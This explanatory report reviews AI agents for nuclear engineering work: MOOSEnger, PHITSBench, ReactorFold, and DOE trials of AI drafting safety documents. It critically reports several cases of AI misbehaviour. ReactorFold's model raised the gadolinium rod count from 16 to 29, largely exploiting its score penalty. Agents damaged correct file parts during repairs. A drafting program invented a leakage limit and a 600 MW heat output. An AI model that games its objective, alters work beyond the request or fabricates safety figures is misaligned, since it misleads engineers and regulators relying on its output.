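Each kernel adds one term to the equation that MOOSE solves. Both kernels here act on the temperature T, so T has to appear under Variables. The boundary condition holds the surface at 600 kelvin, and it works only if the mesh has a boundary called "right". The conduction kernel looks up the conductivity by name as a material property, and the Materials block supplies its value, according to Argonne National Laboratory's copy of the documentation.

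MOOSE stops with an error if the engineer renames T in only one of these places, but not if they type the wrong conductivity.

The file also contains no units. According to a tutorial from Idaho National Laboratory, the file's author chooses the units and has to keep them consistent. An engineer who entered the thickness as 5, meaning millimetres, would get a slab 5 metres thick and an obviously wrong temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees.

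### How MOOSEnger writes and repairs a file

Li, Miller and colleagues first described the MOOSEnger agent in March 2026 and have since revised their paper. MOOSEnger retrieves passages from MOOSE's documentation, community discussions and example input files. It splits the example files between blocks so that the language model receives complete blocks.

The model's draft then goes through a fixed sequence of checks:

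1. Software removes invisible characters and curly quotation marks, which can stop MOOSE from reading a file, and records each change.
2. A parser finds broken syntax and makes small repairs, such as closing a bracket.
3. Another program compares the name of each object type with a list of those that exist in the MOOSE application. It replaces a near miss if it is confident of the match and asks the user if it is not.
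4. MOOSE itself reads the file and reports errors without running the full simulation.
5. A short trial run can reveal problems such as missing files or incompatible options.

Error messages go back to the language model, which revises the file and tries again. Li and colleagues run the checks in a fixed order because an agent that chooses its own steps can skip some of them.

The third check could replace an invented name with the valid name of the wrong boundary condition, hiding an error that would have stopped the run. MOOSEnger reports its replacements, so a reviewer should read that list first.

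The revised version also ties the evidence from each check to an exact revision of the file. This should keep a file from changing after someone has approved it, which AutoSAM's design does not prevent. However, tracing requirements through engineering models is still future work for MOOSEnger, so its records are probably less useful than AutoSAM's for finding where a number came from.

*Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (Abulawi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version from August. The agent interprets the request, searches the examples and tests in MOOSE's source code, reads the relevant files in full and drafts an input. It then checks the draft, repairs it and checks it again. A language server, the kind of software that underlines mistakes in a programmer's editor, gives the line and column of each error. The agent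 can also store lessons for later sessions.

This version is designed for language models that run on an organisation's own computers, because MOOSE projects often involve sensitive or export-controlled data. The local model in the tests was Gemma 4 31B, which AutoDONE also used.

### What counted as a pass

The benchmark has 200 prompts in eight families of 25. The table shows how many passed.

| Family | MOOSEnger with Gemma 4 31B | MOOSEnger with GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 alone |
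|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| Heat conduction over time | 21 | 23 | 0 |
| Solid mechanics | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Plasticity (permanent deformation) | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| Flow through porous material | 17 | 23 | 1 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes equations) | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| Phase field (moving boundaries inside a material) | 17 | 21 | 0 |
| Reactor mesh generation | 22 | 21 | 0 |
| **Total of 200** | **153 (76.5%)** | **179 (89.5%)** | **10 (5%)** |

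Gemma alone failed all 200. Only the last family is specifically nuclear, and it tests the building of meshes, not reactor physics.

MOOSEnger performs far better than the models alone, but the comparison is weak because GPT-5.2 alone had one attempt, with no documentation or error messages. A general coding agent with access to MOOSE and its examples would be a fairer baseline. Li and colleagues plan stronger comparisons, as well as tests that remove one part of MOOSEnger at a time. Until they run them, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from retrieval and how much from repair.

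Some prompts may also resemble examples that the agent can look up. Several cover textbook problems, such as flow in a box with a moving lid. Li and colleagues say they need to document this overlap more clearly.

Abulawi and colleagues conclude that the software around the model accounts for most of the gain. This seems right for getting a file to run at all, but the choice of model still matters. Four families (plasticity, porous flow, fluid flow and phase field) account for 35 of Gemma's 47 failures, and GPT-5.2 passed four to six more prompts than Gemma in each. The paper does not break the failures down by cause.

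It is also unclear whether the August additions improved the results. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper includes GPT-5.2 results for five of the eight families, and the counts in all five exactly match those in the August paper, which probably reused them. The clearest advance is that a local model can now pass about three-quarters of the prompts.

The two papers also define success differently. Abulawi and colleagues say that an input had to run and match the requested physics, geometry, boundary conditions and outputs. Li and colleagues counted an input as a pass if the program ended with exit code 0, which means it reported no failure. Since both papers give the same totals, it is safer to read them as the share of inputs that ran. The same question of what to count as success comes up in tests of language models on radiation codes.

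An input can pass this measure and still be wrong. One heat-conduction prompt describes a plate that is copper on the left and glass on the right, with conductivities of 400 and 1.2 W/m·K. If the model swapped the two numbers, the input would still run and count as a pass. Other prompts require computing the error against an exact solution, but the size of that error does not affect the score.

Abulawi and colleagues write that "even a simulation that runs successfully may be physically wrong". Li and colleagues describe their checks as a first step, short of full verification and validation, and leave modelling assumptions and final engineering decisions to qualified users.

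### A fuel slab with the wrong conductivity

The fuel slab makes the warning concrete. In steady conditions, all the heat produced between the middle and a point at distance x has to flow outwards past that point. If q is the heat produced per cubic metre and k is the conductivity, then:

−k dT/dx = qx

Adding up the temperature drop from the middle to the surface, at distance L, gives:

temperature rise = qL² ÷ (2k)

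The input file has q = 10⁸ W/m³, L = 0.005 m and k = 3 W/m·K, so the rise is:

10⁸ × 0.005² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 417 K

If someone enters 30 instead of 3, the rise is only about 42 K. Both runs converge. With the surface at 600 K, the middle reaches 1,017 K when the value is 3 and 642 K when it is 30, and neither temperature looks absurd.

The mistake is also plausible, because a language model could retrieve a correct value for the wrong fuel. A conductivity of 3 is reasonable for hot uranium dioxide, the ceramic in most reactor fuel, while 30 is roughly right for uranium metal. An engineer who relied on the second run and could accept a temperature rise of 417 K would conclude that the slab can safely produce ten times as much heat as it can.

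| Check | Would it find the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MOOSE's input check and trial run | No | 30 is a valid number |
| Finer mesh | No | The answer settles at 42 K |
| Expected trend | No | The middle is hottest in both runs |
| Energy balance | No | The same heat leaves the surface in both runs |
| Upper limit on fuel temperature | No | The error makes the fuel look cooler |
| Allowed range for the conductivity | Yes, if it is specific to the material | 30 is far too high for uranium dioxide |
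| Hand calculation | Yes, if the engineer looks up the conductivity again | The result is 417 K |
| Measurement | Yes, if a sensor is near the middle | The results differ by 375 K |

Li and colleagues plan to add conservation checks, but an energy balance would not reveal this error, much as the mass balance did not reveal wrong injection rates in the carbon dioxide simulations. Each square metre of surface has to carry away qL = 10⁸ × 0.005 = 500,000 watts, whatever the conductivity. The balance could reveal a heat source that was ten times too small, provided the engineer calculates the 500,000 watts from the specification, not the input file.

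The hand calculation is quick, but it can easily fail as a check. An engineer who copies the conductivity from the input file will also get 42 K and may take the agreement as confirmation. The conductivity has to come from the fuel specification or a materials handbook.

Comparing the input with the prompt would work only if the prompt gave the conductivity, as many of the heat-conduction prompts do. A request for "a slab of ceramic fuel" would leave the model to choose the conductivity.

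### Tests with a known answer

Li and colleagues' revised paper includes ten problems that test more than whether a file runs. These problems use the method of manufactured solutions, a common code verification technique in which the tester chooses the answer first, then works out which heat source or force would produce it.

The simplest problem is diffusion on a square with sides of length 1. The chosen answer is u = sin(πx)sin(πy), which is zero on all four edges. The equation is −∇²u = f. Differentiating u twice in each direction gives:

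f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy)

The prompt gives MOOSEnger the equation, the source f, the boundary conditions and the exact solution. After the run, MOOSE calculates the L² error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the calculated and exact solutions over the square domain.

This test would catch the conductivity mistake. If the input had a diffusion coefficient of 10 instead of 1, the solution would be a tenth of the correct size and the L² error would be about 0.45. A correct input file on a reasonable mesh would give an error close to zero.

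All ten inputs matched their prompts, but only eight ran and met the error limit. The 200-prompt benchmark could have detected the other two failures only if the runs had stopped with an error.

Eight out of ten is encouraging, particularly as the problems include fluid flow and combined heat and stress. But the prompts supplied every constant, so they tested whether MOOSEnger could carry out a complete specification. In a real project, some constants are missing and nobody knows the exact answer. Each test also used only one mesh, and Li and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with finer meshes.

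Abulawi and colleagues demonstrated the August version on a more realistic problem, a six-sided duct from a sodium-cooled reactor. One side of the duct is hotter and expands more, so the duct bends. The case is an international benchmark with a published MOOSE model. Using material properties from the prompt, MOOSEnger produced an input file in 85.6 seconds. It made 25 tool calls and fixed three errors involving invalid solver parameters and an invalid block name.

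MOOSE can detect errors like these by itself. For the physics, the MOOSEnger paper reports that the duct bent in the expected pattern, but gives no figure for the difference from the published result. As with AutoSAM's expected trends, a simulation with a wrong coefficient could still produce the right pattern. Comparing the largest displacement with the published value would be a much better test and would take only about a minute.

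### How a stored lesson could spread a mistake

The August version stores four kinds of information between sessions: user preferences, project facts, lessons learned and verified solutions to errors. Gemma extracts the preferences and facts after each exchange with the user, and the lessons and solutions at the end of a session. MOOSEnger loads a limited set of preferences and facts when a session starts, and searches for relevant lessons each time the user writes a prompt.

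This could save a lot of repeated work. If MOOSEnger has learned that a project's version of MOOSE rejects a certain parameter, it can avoid that parameter next time.

It could also make one mistake much harder to contain. Suppose the slab calculation ran with a conductivity of 30 and Gemma stored "fuel conductivity is 30 W/m·K" as a project fact. A month later, another calculation for the same project could start from that number. An engineer who compared the two would find that they agreed, although both used the same wrong value.

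As a safeguard, the model uses evidence from the checks to avoid storing failed repairs when it extracts lessons and error solutions. Abulawi and colleagues describe no similar test for project facts. The safeguard also depends on what the checks can detect. If deleting a troublesome boundary condition made a file run, MOOSEnger could store the deletion as a verified solution.

Li and colleagues describe stricter rules for stored knowledge in their revised paper. The system checks the knowledge's source, age and supporting evidence before it can be retrieved, and excludes failed or outdated entries. The team has built this process but does not yet routinely use it to collect lessons from separate sessions. Neither paper reports a test with the memory on and off, so it is not known whether the memory helps or how often it stores something wrong.

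Physical values probably need a stricter rule than syntax does. MOOSEnger could require each stored conductivity to include its unit, the material and temperature range it applies to, its source document and the name of the engineer who accepted it. If the value later proved wrong, engineers could search for every input file that used it.

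## Radiation models and fuel layouts: PHITSBench and ReactorFold

The heat output of the fuel slab was given as a number in the input file. To find that number for a real reactor, engineers have to calculate where neutrons travel and how often they split uranium atoms. A similar calculation gives the radiation dose behind a shield. Many of the codes for these calculations use the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer follows simulated particles one at a time and uses random numbers to determine what happens to each.

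### How a Monte Carlo calculation works

The simulated life of one particle is called a history. A chapter of the manual for MCNP, a widely used US code, gives the example of a neutron entering a slab of fissionable material (*MCNP and the Monte Carlo Method*, 2000). The neutron scatters at its first collision and causes a fission at its second, which releases two more neutrons. The slab absorbs one of these and the other escapes. The user chooses which quantities, called tallies, the code records, such as the number of particles that cross a surface or the energy they deposit in a region.

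To build the geometry, the user defines surfaces, such as the cylinders and planes that bound our cooling-water pipe, and the regions between them. The steel, the water and the surrounding air all need regions. *An MCNP6 Primer* (Shultis and Bahadori, 2024) explains that a particle becomes "lost" if it reaches a point that belongs to no region. Lost particles therefore reveal gaps in the geometry, but not a pipe in the wrong place.

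Suppose that a narrow beam of gamma rays from caesium-137 hits a lead plate 5 cm thick. With an attenuation coefficient of 1.25 per centimetre, the fraction that gets through without a collision is:

e^(−1.25 × 5) ≈ 0.00193, or 0.193%

Out of 1 million simulated gamma rays, about 1,930 get through. A random count of n typically varies by about √n, so the relative error is 1 ÷ √1,930, or 2.3 per cent. With 100 million gamma rays, the error falls to 0.23 per cent. Reducing the error to a tenth always takes a hundred times as many simulated particles, so a run that reaches an error of 10 per cent in 2 hours needs 200 hours to reach 1 per cent.

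Now suppose that someone types the density of lead as 13.35 grams per cubic centimetre instead of 11.35:

| Histories | Fraction transmitted, correct density | Fraction transmitted, wrong density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.193% ± 0.004% | 0.064% ± 0.003% |
| 100 million | 0.1930% ± 0.0004% | 0.0642% ± 0.0003% |

The longer run only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The same would happen if the plate stood 20 cm to one side of the beam. Shultis and Bahadori say user error is probably the most important source of inaccuracy, at least for beginners, who also often confuse a tally with the physical quantity they want.

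### How PHITSBench scores an input file

An early agent for such a code, AutoFLUKA (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2024), modified existing input files and relied on a person to check the syntax and judge the results. Ji and Boriskina (2026), in *PHITSBench*, tested whether a language model could also write complete files. They used PHITS, a Japanese Monte Carlo code for shielding, accelerators and medical physics. Their benchmark has 282 tasks based on the code's official examples:

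- In 65 Edit tasks, the model receives a working file and a requested change, such as a new beam energy or material.
- In 131 Repair tasks, it receives a file with one deliberate fault and the resulting error message.
- In 86 Reproduce tasks, it receives only a description of the problem and has to write the whole file.

Software runs each generated file in PHITS. The execution score is 1 if the run finishes without errors and produces all the expected outputs, and 0 otherwise. The software then compares each tally with the result from a reference file, looking at the total and, if the tally has enough data points, the shape of the distribution and the position of its peak. This gives a fidelity score between 0 and 1. For Reproduce tasks:

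score = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × fidelity

Edit and Repair tasks give more weight to fidelity. A task counts as solved if it scores at least 0.95, so a Reproduce file has to run and reach a fidelity of 0.90. Fidelity is an average over the outputs, so in principle a task with ten outputs could pass with one completely wrong.

Running the files catches errors that a text comparison would probably miss. The two versions of the lead calculation differ by one digit, but their results differ by a factor of three. A text comparison could also reject a correct file that looks very different from the reference, for example because its author numbered the regions in another order. The test is stricter than the one for MOOSEnger, which apparently counted any input that ran as a success.

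But execution scoring, like the overlap scores for CAD models, needs a correct reference, which a new design doesn't have. If the reference had the wrong density, a file with the same mistake would pass and a correct file would fail. The scoring also misses errors that don't affect the chosen tallies, such as a missing shield on the far side of the building.

### Scores and common errors

Ji and Boriskina tested GPT-5.4 in five set-ups. Three of them used a catalogue of PHITS rules as well as the manual. A language model had extracted the rules from the PHITS source code, and an expert had corrected and expanded them. In two of these three set-ups, GPT-5.4 worked as an agent that could run PHITS and correct its own files.

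| Set-up | Edit (65) | Repair (131) | Reproduce (86) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62 | 92 | 0 | $0.01 |
| With manual | 60 | 110 | 28 | $0.18 |
| With manual and catalogue | 62 | 116 | 49 | $0.20 |
| Codex, a general coding agent, with both | Not tested | Not tested | 63 | $0.82 |
| The authors' own agent, with both | Not tested | Not tested | 57 | $0.13 |

Information helped far more than extra reasoning. When Ji and Boriskina raised the model's reasoning effort, the number of solved Reproduce tasks rose only from 49 to 52. However, they had refined the catalogue using the same PHITS example library that the benchmark tasks come from, so it might help less on unfamiliar problems. Each result also comes from a single run, and the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

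PHITSBench's own agent failed 29 Reproduce tasks, although the input files it wrote for 25 of them ran. In 19 of the 29, the main fault was a wrong tally. One task asked for a particle count per square centimetre per MeV (a unit of energy), and the agent left out the "per MeV". Another asked for ionisation events, but the agent omitted a keyword, so PHITS counted nuclear reactions by default. The agent had a tool for comparing its tallies with the request, so providing such a tool is not enough to prevent these errors.

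In four of the 29 tasks, GPT-5.4 with the manual and catalogue solved the problem in one attempt, but the agent's repair step damaged correct parts of the file while dealing with an unrelated warning. A reviewer should therefore see every change made during a repair, including those far from the reported error.

Ji and Boriskina also gave Codex four standard physics problems from outside the benchmark. Three results agreed well with reference data. The fourth problem, like the one above, was a narrow gamma-ray beam in lead. Codex obtained an attenuation coefficient of 1.07 per centimetre instead of 1.25 because its tally included scattered gamma rays as well as those that had not collided. The result was 14 per cent too low, although its statistical error was only about 0.1 per cent.

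Ji and Boriskina describe this as a modelling choice rather than an error in the transport calculation. PHITS did calculate the transport correctly, but the agent measured the wrong quantity. An engineer who used 1.07 to design a shield that reduces a narrow beam a thousandfold would specify 6.5 cm of lead instead of 5.5 cm. This mistake makes the shield thicker than necessary, but a wrong tally could just as easily make one too thin.

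### When two wrong answers agree

That happened in tests by the team that develops PHITS, reported in *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026). The team gave five tasks to newer agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6 and Claude Code with Opus 5, and ran each task ten times. One task was to find how much polyethylene would reduce the dose rate from a neutron source to 5 microsieverts per hour.

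Eight runs gave 29 cm of polyethylene and two gave 26 cm. The two lower results omitted the dose from gamma rays that hydrogen in the plastic emits when it captures neutrons, so those shields would have been 3 cm too thin. All ten runs finished normally with no lost particles and met the required statistical error. Sato and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the runs and reading the files.

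PHITSBench recommends repeating a calculation independently or having a person inspect the files. Repetition helps, but repeated runs can share the same error. In a task about a radiation detector, eight runs gave between 23 and 26 counts per second, while two gave 8.0 and 8.6. Both low runs had placed the radiation source exactly on a surface of the geometry, which PHITS can mishandle. The manual has a warning about this, but neither agent found it. An engineer who had only those two runs might have trusted them because they agreed. Both runs used the same language model, Sonnet 5, so it would be safer to repeat a calculation with a different model, and better still to have an engineer build the second input.

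### How ReactorFold proposes a fuel layout

The PHITS agents mostly started from a description of what to model, but *ReactorFold* (Lee, 2025) proposes part of the design itself. It trains a small language model to arrange the rods in a fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that operators load into a reactor as one unit.

The assembly is a 17 by 17 grid of positions, based on the NuScale small reactor. Twenty-five positions are guide tubes for control rods and instruments. In the starting design, 16 of the other 264 positions hold rods containing gadolinium, which absorbs neutrons strongly and gradually burns up, and 248 hold ordinary uranium fuel. The 16 gadolinium rods can be placed in more than 10²⁵ ways.

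Lee judges each layout by three numbers:

- **k_eff** is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A value of 1 means a steady chain reaction. Fresh fuel needs a higher value because it weakens with use, and Lee's target range is 1.02 to 1.08 with the control rods withdrawn.
- **F_q** compares the highest local power with the average. A lower value means less risk of damaging the fuel at a hot spot.
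- **F_ΔH** compares the heat gained by the coolant in the hottest channel with the average.

To turn the grid into text, the software writes one letter for each position, row by row: "f" for fuel, "g" for gadolinium and "c" for a guide tube. Two rows might look like this:

```
ffgffcffcffcffgff
fffcfffffffffcfff
```

During training, each layout follows a short line that gives its k_eff, F_q and F_ΔH. The model learns which layouts go with which values, and a user can then enter the desired values and ask for a layout. Training had three stages:

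1. The model learned from 100,000 random layouts, each simulated in the Monte Carlo code OpenMC with 20,000 histories. All had 16 gadolinium rods.
2. It then learned from 10,000 layouts simulated with 400,000 histories each, which makes the statistical error about 4.5 times smaller. These also had 16 gadolinium rods.
3. In each of 500 steps, the model proposed two layouts for the same ideal values. OpenMC simulated both, and the software adjusted the model to make the better one more likely in future.

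The third stage used this score, where lower is better:

score = 0.6 × F_q + 0.4 × F_ΔH + 100 × (distance of k_eff outside 1.02–1.08)

For comparison, Lee used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best layouts found so far. Its best score was 9.32. ReactorFold's best score was about one-sixth of that, for a layout with k_eff inside the target range and 29 gadolinium rods instead of 16.

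### Why the number of absorber rods changed

Lee describes adding the extra rods as the model's autonomous decision and as evidence that it had learned how absorbers affect a reactor. But according to the methods section, Lee removed the 16-rod limit for the third training stage, so the model went beyond the layouts it had learned from without breaking a rule.

The score gives a simpler explanation for the change. The model chooses letters partly at random, so some of its layouts would have had 17 gadolinium rods by chance. Going from 16 to 29 rods lowered k_eff from about 1.157 to 1.08 or less, an average drop of at least 0.006 per rod. Until k_eff reached the target range, each extra rod therefore improved the score by about 0.6. Lowering F_q by 0.1, a substantial improvement, would have improved it by only 0.06. Training on this score would favour more gadolinium whether or not the model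 had learned any physics.

The genetic algorithm had to keep 16 rods, and none of its layouts reached the target range. With a k_eff of about 1.157, it received a penalty of:

100 × (1.157 − 1.08) = 7.7

Without the penalty, its score would have been about 1.6, almost the same as ReactorFold's. Nearly all of the sixfold gain therefore came from adding absorber, not from arranging the rods better. Lee's random symmetrical layouts also did much better with 24 or 32 rods than with 16.

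Lee calls the comparison strictly fair because each method had 1,000 detailed simulations, although ReactorFold had already used 110,000 simulations in the first two stages. A fairer test would let the genetic algorithm change the number of rods too.

The result could still be useful to an engineer because it suggests that 16 rods are too few for this target, but it does not yet justify building the 29-rod assembly. Lee simulated a two-dimensional slice with fresh fuel and did not include temperature effects or the gradual burning of fuel and gadolinium. As the gadolinium burns up, k_eff and the hot spots will change, so the best layout on the first day may be a poor choice a year later.

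Random error may also account for part of the best score among the 1,000 simulated layouts. Lee does not report simulating the winning layout again with different random numbers and more histories, a check that would take little computing time.

### Translating a design or altering it

A tool that translates a specification should leave the design unchanged. If the specification lists 16 gadolinium rods, an input file with 29 is wrong, even if the calculated k_eff looks better. A tool that alters designs may return 29, but only if the project has allowed it to change the number of rods.

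| | Tool that translates | Tool that may alter the design |
|---|---|---|
| A value differs from the specification | Treat it as an error | Check that the tool was allowed to change it, then ask for a justification |
| Main review | Compare each value with its source | Examine the goal, the limits and the physics left out |
| After a correct result | Review any assumed values | Repeat every analysis that relied on the old design |

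For ReactorFold, the second column would mean asking who chose the k_eff range and why a small departure from it counts for more than a large change in F_q. The fuel-temperature, fuel-cycle and accident calculations would also need repeating with 29 rods. The winning layout is asymmetrical, so its effect on neighbouring assemblies may depend on its orientation in the core.

A design tool's simulation model also needs the first kind of review. Lee's paper gives the rods a centre-to-centre spacing of 1.26 cm and an outside radius of 0.950 cm. Rods that size would overlap, so 0.950 cm is almost certainly the diameter. The mistake is probably only in the paper, because fuel with such low enrichment could hardly reach the reported k_eff without water between the rods. A reviewer should still check the value in the simulation file.

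If instructions are vague, a tool meant to translate a specification can end up making design decisions. In another of Sato and colleagues' tasks, agents had to make a snowman-shaped target "more realistic" and find the proton energy that deposited the most energy in part of it. Each agent built a different snowman, and their answers ranged from 122 to 380 MeV, though each answer was consistent with the geometry that agent had built. Sato and colleagues advise users to state which parts of a model may change and which must stay fixed.

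Software can enforce some of those limits. ReactorFold's software already restores a guide tube if the model writes another letter in its required position. A similar check could count the gadolinium rods and reject any layout that does not have 16. If the number is allowed to change, the software could show "gadolinium rods: 16 → 29" at the top of the result, where the person approving the design change would see it first.

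## From design data to licensing documents: the Department of Energy trials and their critics

The last step for our cooling-water pipe was to write a statement in the safety analysis report about the flow it delivers. A whole plant needs a great many such statements.

In the United States, the format depends on which agency authorises the reactor. The Department of Energy authorises reactors at its own sites based on a documented safety analysis, which has a preliminary version for the design stage. A commercial plant needs a licence from the NRC, which has its own rules about what an application contains. A company that tests a reactor at a national laboratory and later wants to sell it may therefore have to describe the same safety case twice.

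Early in 2026, the department and INL reported on two AI tools that draft such documents. The trials are easy to confuse because both used a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor from the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC).

### Gordian: 208 pages in a day

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian, a tool from the New York company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis into the equivalent part of an NRC licence application. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, a task that typically takes a team of people four to six weeks.

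The 208 pages were a single chapter, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian drew mainly on three safety analyses already written by experts: one for the INL site, one for the generic reactor and one for the DOME test building, which is meant to host small experimental reactors. It could also look up federal regulations and documents in the NRC's library.

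Gordian uses retrieval and cites its sources. Experts also wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step. The modules tell the language model to make only claims it can cite. They also match the source material to NRC requirements, specify the contents of each section and include routines for checking the draft.

An expert then reviewed the chapter for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reports that the reviewer found it rigorous and thorough. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the chapter was what one would expect of "a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 normally means the first version, so the comment gives little indication of how many corrections the chapter still needed. Everstar (2026) refers to several expert reviewers. None of these accounts names a reviewer or gives an error count, so it is hard to judge how strict or independent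 the review was.

The department says that Gordian "comprehensively" identified the information missing from the application. Confirming that would require comparing the flagged gaps with an independent list, and the department has published neither. The spokesperson says only that the tool flagged missing, derived and inconsistent information in the source documents. The spokesperson attributes the chapter's incompleteness to those documents, since a preliminary analysis leaves many things undecided. That seems fair, and flagging a gap is much better than filling it with an unlabelled guess, which AutoSAM's design allows.

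The main error the department acknowledges is that Gordian sometimes confused safety limits with operating ranges. Suppose our cooling water normally leaves the heat exchanger at 33 to 37 °C and must never exceed 40 °C. A draft that gave 33 to 40 °C as the normal range would let operators run the system with no margin. One that gave 37 °C as the safety limit could force a needless shutdown on a hot day. Every number in both drafts comes from the source document and could carry a correct citation, so a reviewer who checked only the citations would miss the mistake.

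This also weakens the department's claim that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred". Deciding whether 40 °C is a limit or part of a range is an inference, and the tool sometimes got it wrong in this trial.

The comparison of one day with four to six weeks leaves out the time experts spent writing the skill modules beforehand and checking the chapter afterwards. The published accounts do not give this time. At five minutes a page, checking 208 pages would take about 17 hours. At 20 minutes a page, which seems more realistic when the reviewer has to look up citations, it would take almost nine working days. If the usual four to six weeks include the team's own checks, the job at the slower rate would be two or three times faster, rather than 20 or 30.

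The department plans to add a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, an agent that compares drafts with NRC guidance, and a scoring rubric that gives Gordian's work a confidence grade. It is also pursuing a formal working group with the NRC. The most useful step is probably a planned pilot with approved safety analyses from volunteers. An approved analysis should have far fewer gaps, so a reviewer could more easily tell what the tool had left out. The pilot would need a more secure computing environment than this trial, which used only public documents.

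### A safety chapter from linked design data

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second trial, which started at an earlier stage. The team used a pre-release Microsoft program to draft a chapter of a preliminary safety analysis from design documents and data. The chapter describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. It assumes that the generic reactor is running in DOME, which can host reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

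The program ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because INL's government cloud did not yet offer anything newer. Separate agents did the research, wrote the text and reviewed it, and another agent coordinated them.

Most of the sources were files the team uploaded, such as system descriptions, hazard evaluations and engineering calculations. The team also linked the program to DeepLynx Nexus, the central store for NRIC's engineering data. To look up a design requirement, the research agent sends a request through a small server, which passes on the user's login credentials. DeepLynx checks them and returns the record. The team changed the agent's instructions so that it has to search DeepLynx before it reports that something is missing.

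A link like this could help when a design changes. If an engineer replaced our 10-inch pipe with a 12-inch one in the database, the next draft could use the new size without anyone uploading a new document. But the language model can still misquote a record after retrieving it. Sinha Roy and colleagues also do not compare drafts made with and without the link, so the trial shows that the link works but not how much it improves the text.

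The program uses three kinds of prompt:

- Agent prompts divide the work among the agents. The program writes these itself.
- Section-generation prompts, which the program also writes, tell the writing agent how to build up a section over several passes.
- Individual section prompts come from the user. They specify the content and level of detail, and can name the source documents to use.

The authors contradict themselves about the section prompts. They write in their description of the workflow that the prompts draw on what safety specialists expected to see, but in their discussion of the results they write that the specialists had no input. The second account would help explain why the specialists later complained that overview sections went into too much detail.

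### Scores and errors

To compare models, the team gave the Microsoft program and two ordinary chatbots the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures. They scored each result from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Microsoft program with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
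| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **3.3** | **5** |

The clearest error concerned the containment building. The design document limits leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both chatbots got this right, but the Microsoft program wrote 10,500, a number that appears in none of the sources. If a test engineer relied on that figure, a building that leaked 8,000 would pass despite exceeding the real limit by 45 per cent.

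Even the perfect scores deserve some caution. Claude wrote that the reactor protection system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, in which the reactor shuts down if any two of four channels call for it, but then described only three channels, A, B and C. The fourth may be described elsewhere, or the source documents may be inconsistent, but a reviewer should have asked about the discrepancy. The paper instead quotes the passage as an example of good technical detail and gives it 5 out of 5.

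Nuclear safety analysts also reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft program. They found that it described features the design does not have, including control with boric acid, which operators of water-cooled reactors dissolve in the coolant. It gave a heat output of 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can accommodate. In both errors, general knowledge about reactors seems to have replaced facts about this one. The draft also contained leftover instructions, first-person comments and parts of the agents' conversations with one another.

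Some of the causes should be easy to fix. The software that indexed the documents could not read tables or images, where many of the numbers were. A length limit cut off some of the agents' conversations before they had finished. The function for checking consistency across the whole document did not work at the time.

The team also varied the retrieval settings. When they accepted passages with a relevance score of only 20 per cent, the draft included plausible features, such as secondary control centres, without a clear basis in the documents. At 100 per cent, it left out real details such as wind and snow loads. At another setting, the draft included a note that some dimensions still needed confirming from a particular engineering report. Sinha Roy and colleagues count this as a drop in quality, but such a note is useful in a draft.

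### The 50 per cent saving is an estimate

The safety analysts thought the draft could save about 50 per cent of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Nobody timed the work with or without the tool. The estimate also rests on one introductory chapter, which is probably easier to draft than the chapters on accidents.

The authors still call the saving "demonstrated", and they predict a saving of more than 50 per cent with any of the models they compared. The 50 per cent figure predates the trial. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, the white paper that planned the study, said the approach could cut both writing and regulatory review by as much as 50 per cent. The Department of Energy repeated that claim in its March announcement. The second trial did not involve a regulator, so it provides no evidence about review time.

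The authors are more careful when they list the study's limits. The reactor was hypothetical and its data incomplete. DOME's approved safety analysis follows an older template, so they had no finished chapter to compare with the draft. They had no objective standard for scoring AI-written nuclear documents, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. They say tools like this need thorough evaluation before anyone adopts them for real applications.

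They also plan to use the tool as much as is feasible for LOTUS, another NRIC test facility. That could be a good opportunity to replace the estimate with a measurement. Two groups of analysts could prepare the same chapter, one with an AI draft and one without, and record how many hours they worked before the same reviewer accepted each version.

### Where applicants and regulators spend their time

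Writing an application faster would shorten only part of the licensing process, because NRC staff then ask questions about the application. In a request for additional information, they ask the applicant for an explanation, more data or a new analysis. One round typically takes 60 to 90 days. The small-reactor developer NuScale received more than 4,000 such questions about its design.

Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, used a language model to classify 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors. Responses to these requests made up 69 per cent of the documents. The most common subjects were structural engineering and thermal-hydraulics, which cover our pipe's stress and flow calculations. In 95 per cent of the documents, the model found no "blocking issue", such as a wait for NRC guidance or a supplier's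 data.

Argonne researcher Akshay Dave's slides sum this up by saying that information exchange dominates the interaction between the NRC and applicants (Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, uses the same data). This is plausible, but the analysis counts documents, not hours, and a one-page reply counts as much as a long report. An answer without a blocking issue can also take a lot of work. The team's own cost model shows how much:

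| Type of question | Share of questions | Hours for each | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
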